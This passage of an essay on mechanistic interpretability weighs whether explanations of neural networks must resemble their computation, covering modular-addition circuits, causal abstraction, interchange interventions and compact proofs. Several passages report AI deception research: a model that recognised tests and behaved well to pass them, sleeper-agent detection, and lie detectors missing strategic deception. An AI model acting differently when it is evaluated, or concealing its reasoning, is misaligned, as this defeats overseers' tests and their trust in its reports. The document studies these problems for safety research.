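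Later work disputes what these networks learned. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to whole groups of neurons in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found the same filled disc of midpoints in both. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Part of the disagreement is about which kind of resemblance matters, because the 2023 evidence came mainly from output scores and their gradients, while the newer evidence comes mainly from the geometry of groups of neurons.

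Even the shared circular arrangement of numbers may be less universal than it seems. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met their strict test for it, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes it as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

The argument for resemblance does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because the Clock and the Pizza would return the same sums. But the dispute does show that resemblance is hard to establish, since researchers still disagree about the procedure in a network whose inputs and outputs all fit in one table.

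### Prediction, repair and misleading self-reports

If two accounts agree on every answer, why care which one resembles the process? Researchers offer three practical reasons.

The first reason is that predicting a model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs may require it. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that people can anticipate how a system will behave in new situations only if they know how its parts work together. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When people stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem, but researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that responded both to pictures of things and to their written names, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

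CLIP is good evidence that knowing a network's parts can suggest where to look for failures. It is weaker evidence that this knowledge is necessary, since anyone who thought of labelling an apple could have found the mistake by trying it. The Pizza network is better evidence for that. Someone who knew only that it always added correctly could not have predicted which sums would fail after someone deleted its circles, but a person with the Pizza account could identify them.

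For the undamaged network, though, the rule "add and wrap around at 59" predicts every answer. The rule is shorter than either algorithm and doesn't describe any of the network's steps. So Olah's argument supports compact descriptions in general, whether or not they resemble the computation. Resemblance helps mainly where the simple rule might fail. Whether prediction alone is enough for a good explanation is a separate debate.

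The second reason is that engineers need to know which part to repair. If Claude made mistakes in addition, an engineer who believed its self-report would look for a faulty carrying step that may not exist. The *Polymer* experiment shows that a better account can help an engineer find a part that changes the answer. But the same 6-and-9 feature is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and columns of costs, so a repair designed for sums could affect those too.

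The known mechanism may also be incomplete. Another experiment from the same research studied how Claude declines to answer questions about people it doesn't know. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which the researchers took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Some repairs don't require knowing the mechanism, since one can retrain a model on examples of the right answer. Other repairs seem to require an accurate account of the part one changes and of whatever else depends on it, but not of the whole network.

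The third reason is that a model's account of itself may be misleading. Anthropic argues that seeing a model's mechanisms would let people check whether it is aligned with human values and deserves trust. The addition case is a small example, in which researchers could contradict Claude's account of its steps because they had independent evidence about them.

This was an easy case, however, because the task was simple and there is no sign that Claude was trying to hide anything. According to the researchers, it learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. A model that concealed its reasoning might be much harder to catch. The sleeper-agent detector shows that some problems can be detected without finding the mechanism, but such a detector can't identify which step of a self-report is false. An explanation that resembles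 the computation seems hard to replace for that purpose, which makes this the strongest of the three reasons, though also the narrowest.

### How much likeness is enough?

An explanation that matched a network completely would contain every weight, so it would be as large as the network and as hard to read. Olah points out that operating systems are also very large and that people often understand them eventually, though he expects the work on networks to be at least as difficult. He is replying to people who want a short, simple answer, and he doesn't address here what an explanation may leave out.

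A better reply comes from *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, which discusses whether deep neural networks (DNNs) explain how animals see. The paper notes that all scientific models leave some things out and include some that are false. Researchers who compare a network's layers with brain areas don't claim that each layer has as many units as the area has neurons. A model only has to be accurate about the features that the researcher attributes to the system. By the same standard, leaving out a network's thousands of neurons doesn't make a circuit diagram with two boxes wrong, unless someone claims that the boxes are all there is.

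The other objection is that one system can have several correct descriptions. David Marr's scheme has three levels: what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the hardware it runs on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place explanatory faithfulness at the level of the algorithm, but algorithms can be more or less abstract.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one strategy, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one find a number from several of its remainders. Suppose that a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.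 In a network, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a fuzzier set of candidates, and the correct sum is where the sets overlap. McCracken and colleagues compare this shared strategy to a textbook search algorithm, which is the same whether a programmer stores its data in a linked list or a queue.

| Level | Description of a network that adds and wraps around at 59 |
| --- | --- |
| What it computes | The remainder when a + b is divided by 59 |
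| Abstract algorithm | Combine several partial clues about the sum and choose the answer that fits them all |
| Specific algorithm | Place a and b on circles, take the midpoint and find its slice |
| Implementation | Multiply these lists of numbers by these matrices |

Someone who wants an explanation to resemble the computation can accept all four rows, because the explanation can resemble it at a chosen level, and differences below that level don't count against it. The Clock and the Pizza are competing explanations in the third row, but on McCracken and colleagues' view both fit the second.

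The problem with this reply is that resemblance gets easier as the description gets more abstract. Claude's "near 92" and "ends in 5" are also partial clues that together leave one answer, so in the second row Claude and the small network do much the same thing. That may be a real insight, but we can't predict from it which sums would fail if someone deleted a circle. A researcher who chooses the level of abstraction after seeing the results can nearly always find one at which the explanation fits.

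Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. The right choice depends on the purpose, since a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more detail than a rough attempt at steering. Researchers should therefore state the level of precision, and the features they claim to match, before they test an explanation. They also need a definition of matching that an explanation could fail to meet, and causal abstraction tries to supply one.

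## When does a proposed algorithm match a network?

Causal abstraction compares an algorithm with a network by making corresponding changes to both and checking whether they still agree. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare this to studying weather or an economy, where researchers group a huge number of small variables into a few large ones. A forecaster can reason about a storm front without tracking each molecule of air, as long as the effects of fronts on one another are consistent with how the molecules behave. Unlike with weather, researchers can measure and change every number in a network exactly, so they can hold claims about its structure to a strict standard.

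### The same swap in an algorithm and a network

Suppose that a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone proposes that it first forms S = a + b and then outputs S + c. One can test the proposal in four steps:

1. Write the algorithm as a *causal model*, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The variables in this example are a, b, c, S and the output.
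2. Propose a map that links S to some part of the network, such as a group of neurons in one layer.
3. Choose two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. Run the algorithm and the network on the source, and record the value of S and the activations of the linked part.
4. Run both again on the base, but put the recorded value in place of S and the recorded activations in place of the linked part. Let everything else run as usual, then compare the two outputs.

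The replacement in step 4 is an *interchange intervention*. It is the same operation on the network as activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts the result.

With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, S is 9 on the source. The algorithm normally outputs 6 for the base, but with S set to 9 it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, it passes this test. It would have output 6 if the swap had no effect, or 15 if the swap made it answer for the source instead.

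One success still proves little. Each number in this source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so a part that carried b + c, or a + c, would also give 12. A less regular source separates the possibilities:

| What the swapped part carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 11 |
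| c | 9 | 13 |
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 16 |
| b + c | 12 | 18 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 21 |

Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output ÷ swaps tested

If a, b and c each run from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source.

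The full theory demands more than matching outputs. Write N for the network, A for the algorithm, i for an intervention on the network, ω(i) for the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ for the map that translates a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm. Then for every input x and every intervention i that the map covers,

τ(N_i(x)) = A_ω(i)(x).

If an algorithm is a perfect abstraction of a network, then changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm with it. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) checks only the outputs, and only for values that some real input produces, so a perfect IIA is a weaker condition than a perfect abstraction.

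### Where a variable can be

The simplest maps link each variable to its own group of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task from animal psychology called hierarchical equality. The subject sees two pairs of items and should answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. For example, the correct answer for a pair of circles and a pair of squares is yes. The obvious algorithm checks whether the items in each pair match, then compares the two results.

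In a small hand-built network, one neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. Both neurons are zero exactly when the first two inputs are equal. Neither neuron is enough alone, because each is also zero when its difference is negative. The variable "the first pair matches" therefore corresponds to the two neurons together.

In trained networks, the parts of an algorithm rarely match separate groups of neurons. Researchers could not match this algorithm to groups of neurons in a trained network until they applied a rotation. A rotation describes the same activations along new axes, each of which mixes many neurons, just as a position in a city can be described by its distance north-east and north-west instead of north and east. After the rotation, researchers swap the values along some of the new axes and leave the others unchanged.

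*Distributed alignment search* finds the rotation automatically. It starts with an arbitrary rotation, performs swaps, and adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs move closer to the algorithm's predictions. Because the algorithm under test supplies the training targets for the map, researchers have to score the result on swaps not used in training. Even then, a powerful enough search may find a match that is due more to the map than to the network.

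### What a partial match means

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried the three-number task on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that they trained further until it added perfectly. In each layer, they looked for 256 directions, out of several thousand, that carried a single number, the sum of two numbers, or the complete sum.

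Up to layer 4, each of the three numbers (a, b and c) could be found separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only the complete sum could be found. Between these layers, no interesting algorithm fitted perfectly. The sum a + b scored higher than the sums of the other two pairs, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right and has access to a, but not c, when it processes b.

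The complete sum had a perfect score in every layer, even the early ones where the model had not yet added anything. If we replace everything in a layer that bears on the answer, the model outputs the source input's answer, whether or not it has started adding. The "algorithm" that computes a + b + c in one step specifies no intermediate steps that the test could show to be wrong.

Pîslar and colleagues treat IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness and ask what a score of 70% would mean. The algorithm might be mostly right, or it might be a completely misleading account of the network. For comparison, if we tested all million pairs, a part with no effect on the output would score 6.7%, because a + b is the same for the base and the source that often. A part that carried the complete sum would score 10%, because c is the same that often. So 70% would be far above chance in this task, though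 it might not be impressive on a yes-or-no task. But IIA counts a near miss as a total failure, and the average doesn't show whether the account is right for 70% of inputs or slightly off for all of them.

Earlier researchers looked for the largest set of inputs on which an algorithm passed every swap. Pîslar and colleagues combine algorithms, each covering some of the inputs, and assign the remaining inputs to a one-step algorithm, which has no intermediate steps to test. They call the share of inputs not assigned to the one-step algorithm the *strength* of the hypothesis. Researchers can always raise faithfulness by assigning more inputs to the one-step algorithm, which lowers strength, so neither number is very informative without the other.

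In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. Each single algorithm tested was perfectly faithful on at most about half of the inputs, while one combination of algorithms covered 75% and another 88%. However, the procedure assigns inputs to algorithms based on which swaps have succeeded. That does little harm when researchers can test all 64 inputs, but on an open-ended task they would also need a way to tell which algorithm a new input belongs to.

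### Thousands of perfect explanations for one tiny network

A perfect score doesn't establish that an algorithm matches the network either, because several different algorithms can have one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to count the explanations that pass. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

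One can build XOR from simpler logic gates in many ways, and they counted 56 formulas within the depth they allowed. For example:

- A or B, but not both
- A and not B, or B and not A

The intermediate gates of both formulas could be placed in groups of neurons with perfect IIA, and there were 159 such placements in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, as researchers do when they first find a circuit and then interpret it. They deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then searched for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

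One neuron can have more than one reading. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0 when both are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we raise the threshold to 1.5. The reading also has to fit the readings of the neurons before and after it, but many combinations of readings fit together.

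The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates.

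Some of these explanations conflict less than the totals suggest. If two circuits can each compute XOR alone, one may be a backup for the other. Méloux and colleagues count two placements of the same algorithm as incompatible, which seems too strict for a reader who only wants to know the algorithm. The success of two different formulas is harder to dismiss, because someone who had tested only one would have reported a perfect match and stopped.

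These results also may not apply to language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from noise, so few tests could expose a wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. This suggests the problem isn't confined to logic gates, though the part they searched was still tiny. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

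### Maps that supply the algorithm themselves

Méloux and colleagues linked variables directly to groups of neurons. A researcher who is allowed to transform the activations first has much more freedom, and can even find a variable that no part of the network holds.

Geiger, Harding and Icard show this with another circuit for hierarchical equality. One part records whether the first pair matches. A second part takes all four items and computes the final answer directly, so no part records whether the second pair matches. But that can be worked out from the first check and the final answer. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match too. A map can therefore define "the second pair matches" as a combination of the two parts, which lets the obvious algorithm pass. The corresponding interventions are awkward because they replace several of the circuit's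 rules at once, but they have the right effects.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. If the map may be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that satisfies five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
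- In each layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and has its parts in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

They consider these conditions reasonable for real networks. The match covers interchange interventions, in which the new values come from actual inputs.

The conditions suggest that such a map could work by identifying the input from its activations, which are distinct for every input, then computing the algorithm's variables itself and placing them on separate axes. After a swap, the map must convert the values on these axes back into activations, and it can return ones that make the network give the predicted output. In the adding example, it would map the activations for (1, 2, 3) to S = 3 and c = 3. After S is changed to 9, it would return activations that make the network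 output 12, even if the network never computed a + b. This is close to Newman's objection that one can always define a relation with the required structure.

The proof shows only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps. They compared three kinds: one that leaves the neurons as they are, one that rotates them, and a reversible neural network that can bend the space of activations. On hierarchical equality, the reversible network matched the obvious algorithm to a small network almost perfectly in every layer. Rotations matched it less well in the third layer than in earlier layers, so someone who used only rotations might conclude that the separate checks on the two pairs had mostly disappeared by then. With the reversible network, the match exceeded 80% even for networks with random weights.

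The more striking experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With the most flexible maps, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size on swaps that weren't used to train the maps, even though the models themselves were untrained and had learned nothing about names.

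In the same experiment, one Pythia model began to learn the task only about 3,000 steps into training. The most complex map matched it almost perfectly from the start, but simpler maps reached a perfect match only later, and rotations came close only at the end. So the complexity of the map needed for a match may be informative about the model, even when the score isn't. But nobody knows how much complexity to allow. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled the same question about probes, where a powerful classifier may learn a property itself instead of finding it in the activations.

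### What it takes to implement a computation

Philosophers debated a version of this problem long before researchers studied language models. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a physical system implements a computation whenever someone can map its states onto the computation's states, then implementation is trivial. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have distinct parts whose causal relations mirror those in the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard read Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger triviality argument, because it applies even to accounts that require the causal relations to match.

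Under a proposed principle called "no computation without abstraction", a system implements an algorithm only if one can redescribe the system's variables without losing information and then group the new variables so that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the result. The theorem shows how easy this necessary condition is to meet.

The theorem worries them surprisingly little. If we want to explain only one precisely defined behaviour, they are inclined to accept the condition as sufficient too. With a map that passes, we know how to change one variable while leaving the others alone, and what will happen if we do. A good explanation provides this knowledge, on a popular view of causal explanation. They even suggest treating the theorem as good news, since it guarantees that such controls exist. In practice, we may be unable to find them. Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm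 that copies the first item before doing anything else, and even their flexible maps scored only about 50% on it.

People usually want to know what a system will do in cases that nobody has tested, and Geiger, Harding and Icard think this explains why some perfect matches seem fake. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by checking whether the items in each pair are the same and then comparing the results, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. The arrows only have to reach the part of the mind that registers sameness. If the algorithm matches the child only through a contrived map, we have no reason to expect this success. The researchers therefore want the algorithm's variables to correspond to parts or directions that are "native" to how the system works.

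A 2025 study by Huang and colleagues provides some evidence that locating an algorithm's variables in a model, using only linear maps, helps to predict when the model will get unfamiliar versions of a task right.

This seems the best available answer, but it makes whether a network implements an algorithm depend partly on which new cases we care about. It also requires a harder test than many studies run. The maps for random Pythia models passed tests on new swaps, so the new cases must differ in kind from those used to find the map. Generalisation also can't distinguish between two algorithms that would both extend correctly to every new case.

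Permissive maps also lead to permissive claims about what a network represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a part represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. They think that under the contrived map, the second circuit meets these conditions for representing whether the first pair matches. However, they can identify what does the representing only by the changes one would make to the circuit's rules, not as a set of states of its parts.

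### Simpler maps and shorter explanations

Most researchers avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations. This blocks the lookup trick, and the Pythia results suggest that linear maps do separate trained models from random ones. But a network might store some information non-linearly. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size. In 2025 Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but researchers who search only with linear maps would not find one.

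Linear maps don't solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, either. Their 159 placements needed no rotation at all.

Another option is to prefer short explanations. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, start from the *minimum description length* principle, which splits the cost of describing something in two:

L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation)

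L is a length in bits. The first term on the right is the length of the explanation, and the second is the length of the corrections needed to recover the behaviour from it. Gauderis and colleagues set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the shortest explanation that reaches it, rather than minimising the total. Faithfulness applies to each part separately, so one must be able to reconstruct roughly what each part does from its description. Calling a part "a mathematical function" would be true but would fail this test.

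They also distinguish the bits needed to describe a network's parts and wiring from the bits needed to say what the parts mean to a person. Suppose a new way of dividing the network shortens the description of the parts by 400 bits but takes 500 more bits to explain what they mean. The explanation as a whole is worse because it is 100 bits longer.

If we counted the map as part of the explanation, this approach would heavily penalise Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps, because a map that looks up every input is very long. It helps less when competing explanations are similarly simple. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node, and report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. How long the explanation of a part needs to be also depends on what the reader already knows. Gauderis and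 colleagues suggest giving shorter codes to the kinds of structure that people are likely to understand, such as sparse ones, but someone has to choose the code. Their paper is theoretical and covers how to divide a network, but leaves describing and validating the parts to other work.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead ask whether two networks share an algorithm, without specifying the algorithm. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

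Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so the method samples some. To compare two networks, it alters components of one that don't affect the behaviour and treats the resulting variant as another implementation of the same algorithm. It then tests whether the original network's activations are closer to the variant's or to the other network's, where "closer" means that a linear transformation converts one set of activations into the other more accurately. The variant should be closer about half the time if the two networks share an algorithm, and nearly always if they don't. The score runs from 0, when the variant is always closer, to 1, when each is closer half the time.

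They tested this on a task with known answers, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count to detect duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The method therefore identified the broad families as well as the exact matches.

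On the task of completing sentences with the right name, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies. If the pattern holds up, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply what they learn about this task to one many times larger. A couple of pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

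This method avoids choosing among thousands of algorithms, but it still relies on some of the assumptions behind that choice. To make siblings of a language model, researchers must already know which components belong to its circuit, and Méloux and colleagues found many valid circuits in one network. The method also uses a linear measure of closeness. Two networks that share an algorithm could still be hard to explain, because the method doesn't reveal what the algorithm is.

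### Accepting several explanations

The remaining option is to stop expecting a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations. These posit different basic entities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient.

In a recent dispute about distributed alignment search, Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention may activate a dormant pathway, one that the network doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still allowed people to predict and control the model. Both sides can be right, because an explanation can be a reliable guide to the effects of interventions without describing how the network works when no one intervenes.

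Whether several explanations are acceptable depends on how they differ. An engineer who wants to change an output can use any explanation that predicts the effect of the change. The difference matters, however, when researchers check Claude's claim that it carried a 1 when it added 36 and 59. If an algorithm with a carrying step and one without it both passed every test, researchers could no longer use either to show that the claim was false. They would need another test for which the two algorithms predict different results, or a reason to prefer one of the maps.

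## Can an explanation do without resemblance if it predicts, proves or helps?

When several algorithms pass every test as explanations of the same network, researchers can ask what each is useful for instead of which one the network runs. Some judge an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task. Others want to report a system's beliefs and desires, or to prove that the system performs well. None of these aims obviously requires an explanation to share the structure of the network's computation.

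### Judging an explanation by its task

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to try to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in late November 2025, explains why it stopped. The team now advises researchers to pick a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, and then a *proxy task*, a measurable task on current models that tracks progress towards the goal. It also advises them to try simple methods first, such as rewording the prompt, and to use complicated ones only if those fail.

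In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), the team's leader, Neel Nanda, illustrated the approach with Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to know how the model recognised a test to do this. They had made the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better.

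The team had several reasons for the change. Current models do more that is worth explaining, but most existing methods struggle with long chains of reasoning and models that act over many steps. Complete reverse-engineering still looks far off. SAEs leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of going away, and backup pathways make ablations hard to interpret.

The team also learned from its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations with a given number of active features, but later realised that it didn't know what a lower error meant if it wasn't zero. The team learned more by testing the prediction that a classifier built from interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly wrong. It still considers SAEs useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

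Mechanistic explanations can still do well by this standard. If one direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply, which researchers can test. But the explanation gets credit for the successful prediction, whether or not it resembles the rest of the computation.

### Success that ends without warning

Judging explanations by their usefulness is risky because a useful explanation may stop working unnoticed when conditions change. Suppose a later Claude model recognises tests in a way that the old direction doesn't capture. Researchers subtract the direction, run the tests and find that the model misbehaves 0% of the time, which is the same result a safe model would give.

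Google DeepMind describes a similar problem with a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. This illustrates Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, sees this as the risk that runs through the whole framework. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who pursue both understanding and a metric will end up pursuing only the metric.

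The team replies that researchers should keep looking for flaws in their own proxy tasks, test on different kinds of data, and replace any task that no longer measures progress toward the goal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda also recommended using a portfolio of methods, each of which adds some confidence that a system is safe. A portfolio helps much less if its methods fail under the same conditions, for example because they all depend on the same assumption about how models represent concepts.

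A better reply is that mechanistic explanations can also fail without warning. Researchers expected SAE classifiers to be robust because people could understand their features, but this was mostly wrong. I think this is a good argument against relying on the explanations we have, but a weaker one against aiming for resemblance, because SAEs only approximate a model's activations. The Pizza account of modular addition at least identified which sums a damaged network would get wrong. An explanation that only reports success on a task doesn't show where to expect failure.

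### Reporting beliefs and goals

People often predict what someone will do in an unfamiliar situation from what that person believes and wants, without knowing anything about their neurons. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to explain AI systems this way too.

He thinks a list of active concepts isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a whole proposition isn't enough, because it matters whether a system believes a war has started or has the goal of starting one.

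Chalmers proposes the challenge of *thought logging*. A thought logger would use the computational facts about an AI system and relevant facts about its surroundings to produce a running list of the system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A rule would make these entries correct, however the system's circuits are arranged.

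Chalmers also imagines logs that include the system's reasons. Such a log would be correct only if the earlier attitudes it lists as reasons helped produce the later ones, so it would have to share some of the system's causal structure. A log that also included the mechanisms behind each attitude would have to share more of that structure.

But what makes an entry true? In 1974 David Lewis imagined knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and having to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from that. Chalmers poses the same problem for AI, starting from computational facts. He draws on two principles common to many theories of mental content:

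- *Information*: a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions.
- *Use*: a state represents whatever the behaviour and further processing it drives are directed at.

Kenneth Li and colleagues found evidence of both kinds in a network they trained on the board game Othello. A probe could detect from the network's activations whether a given square held a black piece. When they changed the activations so that the probe detected a white piece instead, the network's moves became better suited to a board with a white piece on that square.

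Researchers edited a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A log describing the model as believing that the tower was in Rome would predict the first two answers correctly and the third incorrectly. Descriptions of a model's beliefs can therefore also become unreliable without warning.

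One could object that there may be no fact about what such a model believes. Chalmers accepts that nobody has a complete theory of what gives internal states their content. Explaining content by the information a state carries works fairly well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Explaining it by how the state is used works better for those concepts but often leaves several interpretations open. He replies that partial theories, limited to certain systems or attitudes, may be enough to make progress, and he expects the project to take decades.

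He offers *generalised propositional attitudes* to those who doubt that AI systems have minds. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal, whether or not it has a mind. This seems a good reply, but it doesn't help much with the Eiffel Tower example, because even if we count the edited model as having a generalised belief, we still have to find out which prompts that belief affects.

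In practice, most current methods also require researchers to choose the proposition in advance, so they would miss a goal that nobody had anticipated. In 2024 Feng and colleagues partly addressed this by combining probes for names and countries with one that detects which name goes with which country. This let them recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" without training a separate probe for each. But their method covers only a narrow range of statements.

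### From an explanation to a proof

A proof covers every input within its assumptions, including inputs that nobody has tried. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore turned explanations of small transformers into proofs about how often the transformers are right. Write M for the model, D for a probability distribution over inputs and b for the guaranteed level. Each proof establishes a statement of the form:

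average accuracy of M over D ≥ b

There are two simple ways to get such a statement. One is to set b to zero, which requires no work and is useless. The other is to run the model on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes far too long for any large model. This *brute-force proof* is the baseline, and a good explanation should let us prove nearly as high a bound with much less calculation.

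Gross and colleagues trained 151 models, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. They attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1, so in the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets a little over half of the attention.

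There are 64^4 possible lists, or about 16.8 million. The first shortcut uses the fact that an attention head takes a weighted average. If the model is right about all the simpler lists such as 12, 12, 50, 7 and 30, 30, 50, 7, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right about 12, 30, 50, 7. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Shorter proofs also use the facts that attention rises steadily with the size of a number and hardly depends on which number comes last.

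| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate arithmetic operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Use the full explanation, without one technique for combining parts | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Also simplify two components, with careful limits on the error | 61.0% | 2 million |
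| Also simplify two components, with cruder limits on the error | 0.0003% | 4 million |

The guarantees get weaker because a proof must assume the worst about anything it leaves unexplained. For example, suppose a score is the sum of two parts, y and −y + z, where y is between 0 and 10 and z is between −1 and 1. The y's cancel, so the lowest possible score is −1. Someone who minimizes each part separately gets 0 and −11, and can guarantee only −11. Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on y can move the −y into the first part and guarantee −1. The fourth row lacks this technique, and adding it doubled the guarantee.

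Gross and colleagues also found that a more faithful explanation tends to give a better bound for a proof of the same length. Some proofs treat the attention scores as depending only on the size of the number attended to. They could guarantee higher accuracy for models that came closer to this pattern, although the relationship was loose.

### Do proofs bring resemblance back?

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says that researchers generally need causal-mechanistic explanations to get nontrivial bounds. The brute-force proof is an exception, since it gives a perfect bound without explaining anything, but it is only possible when there are few enough inputs to check.

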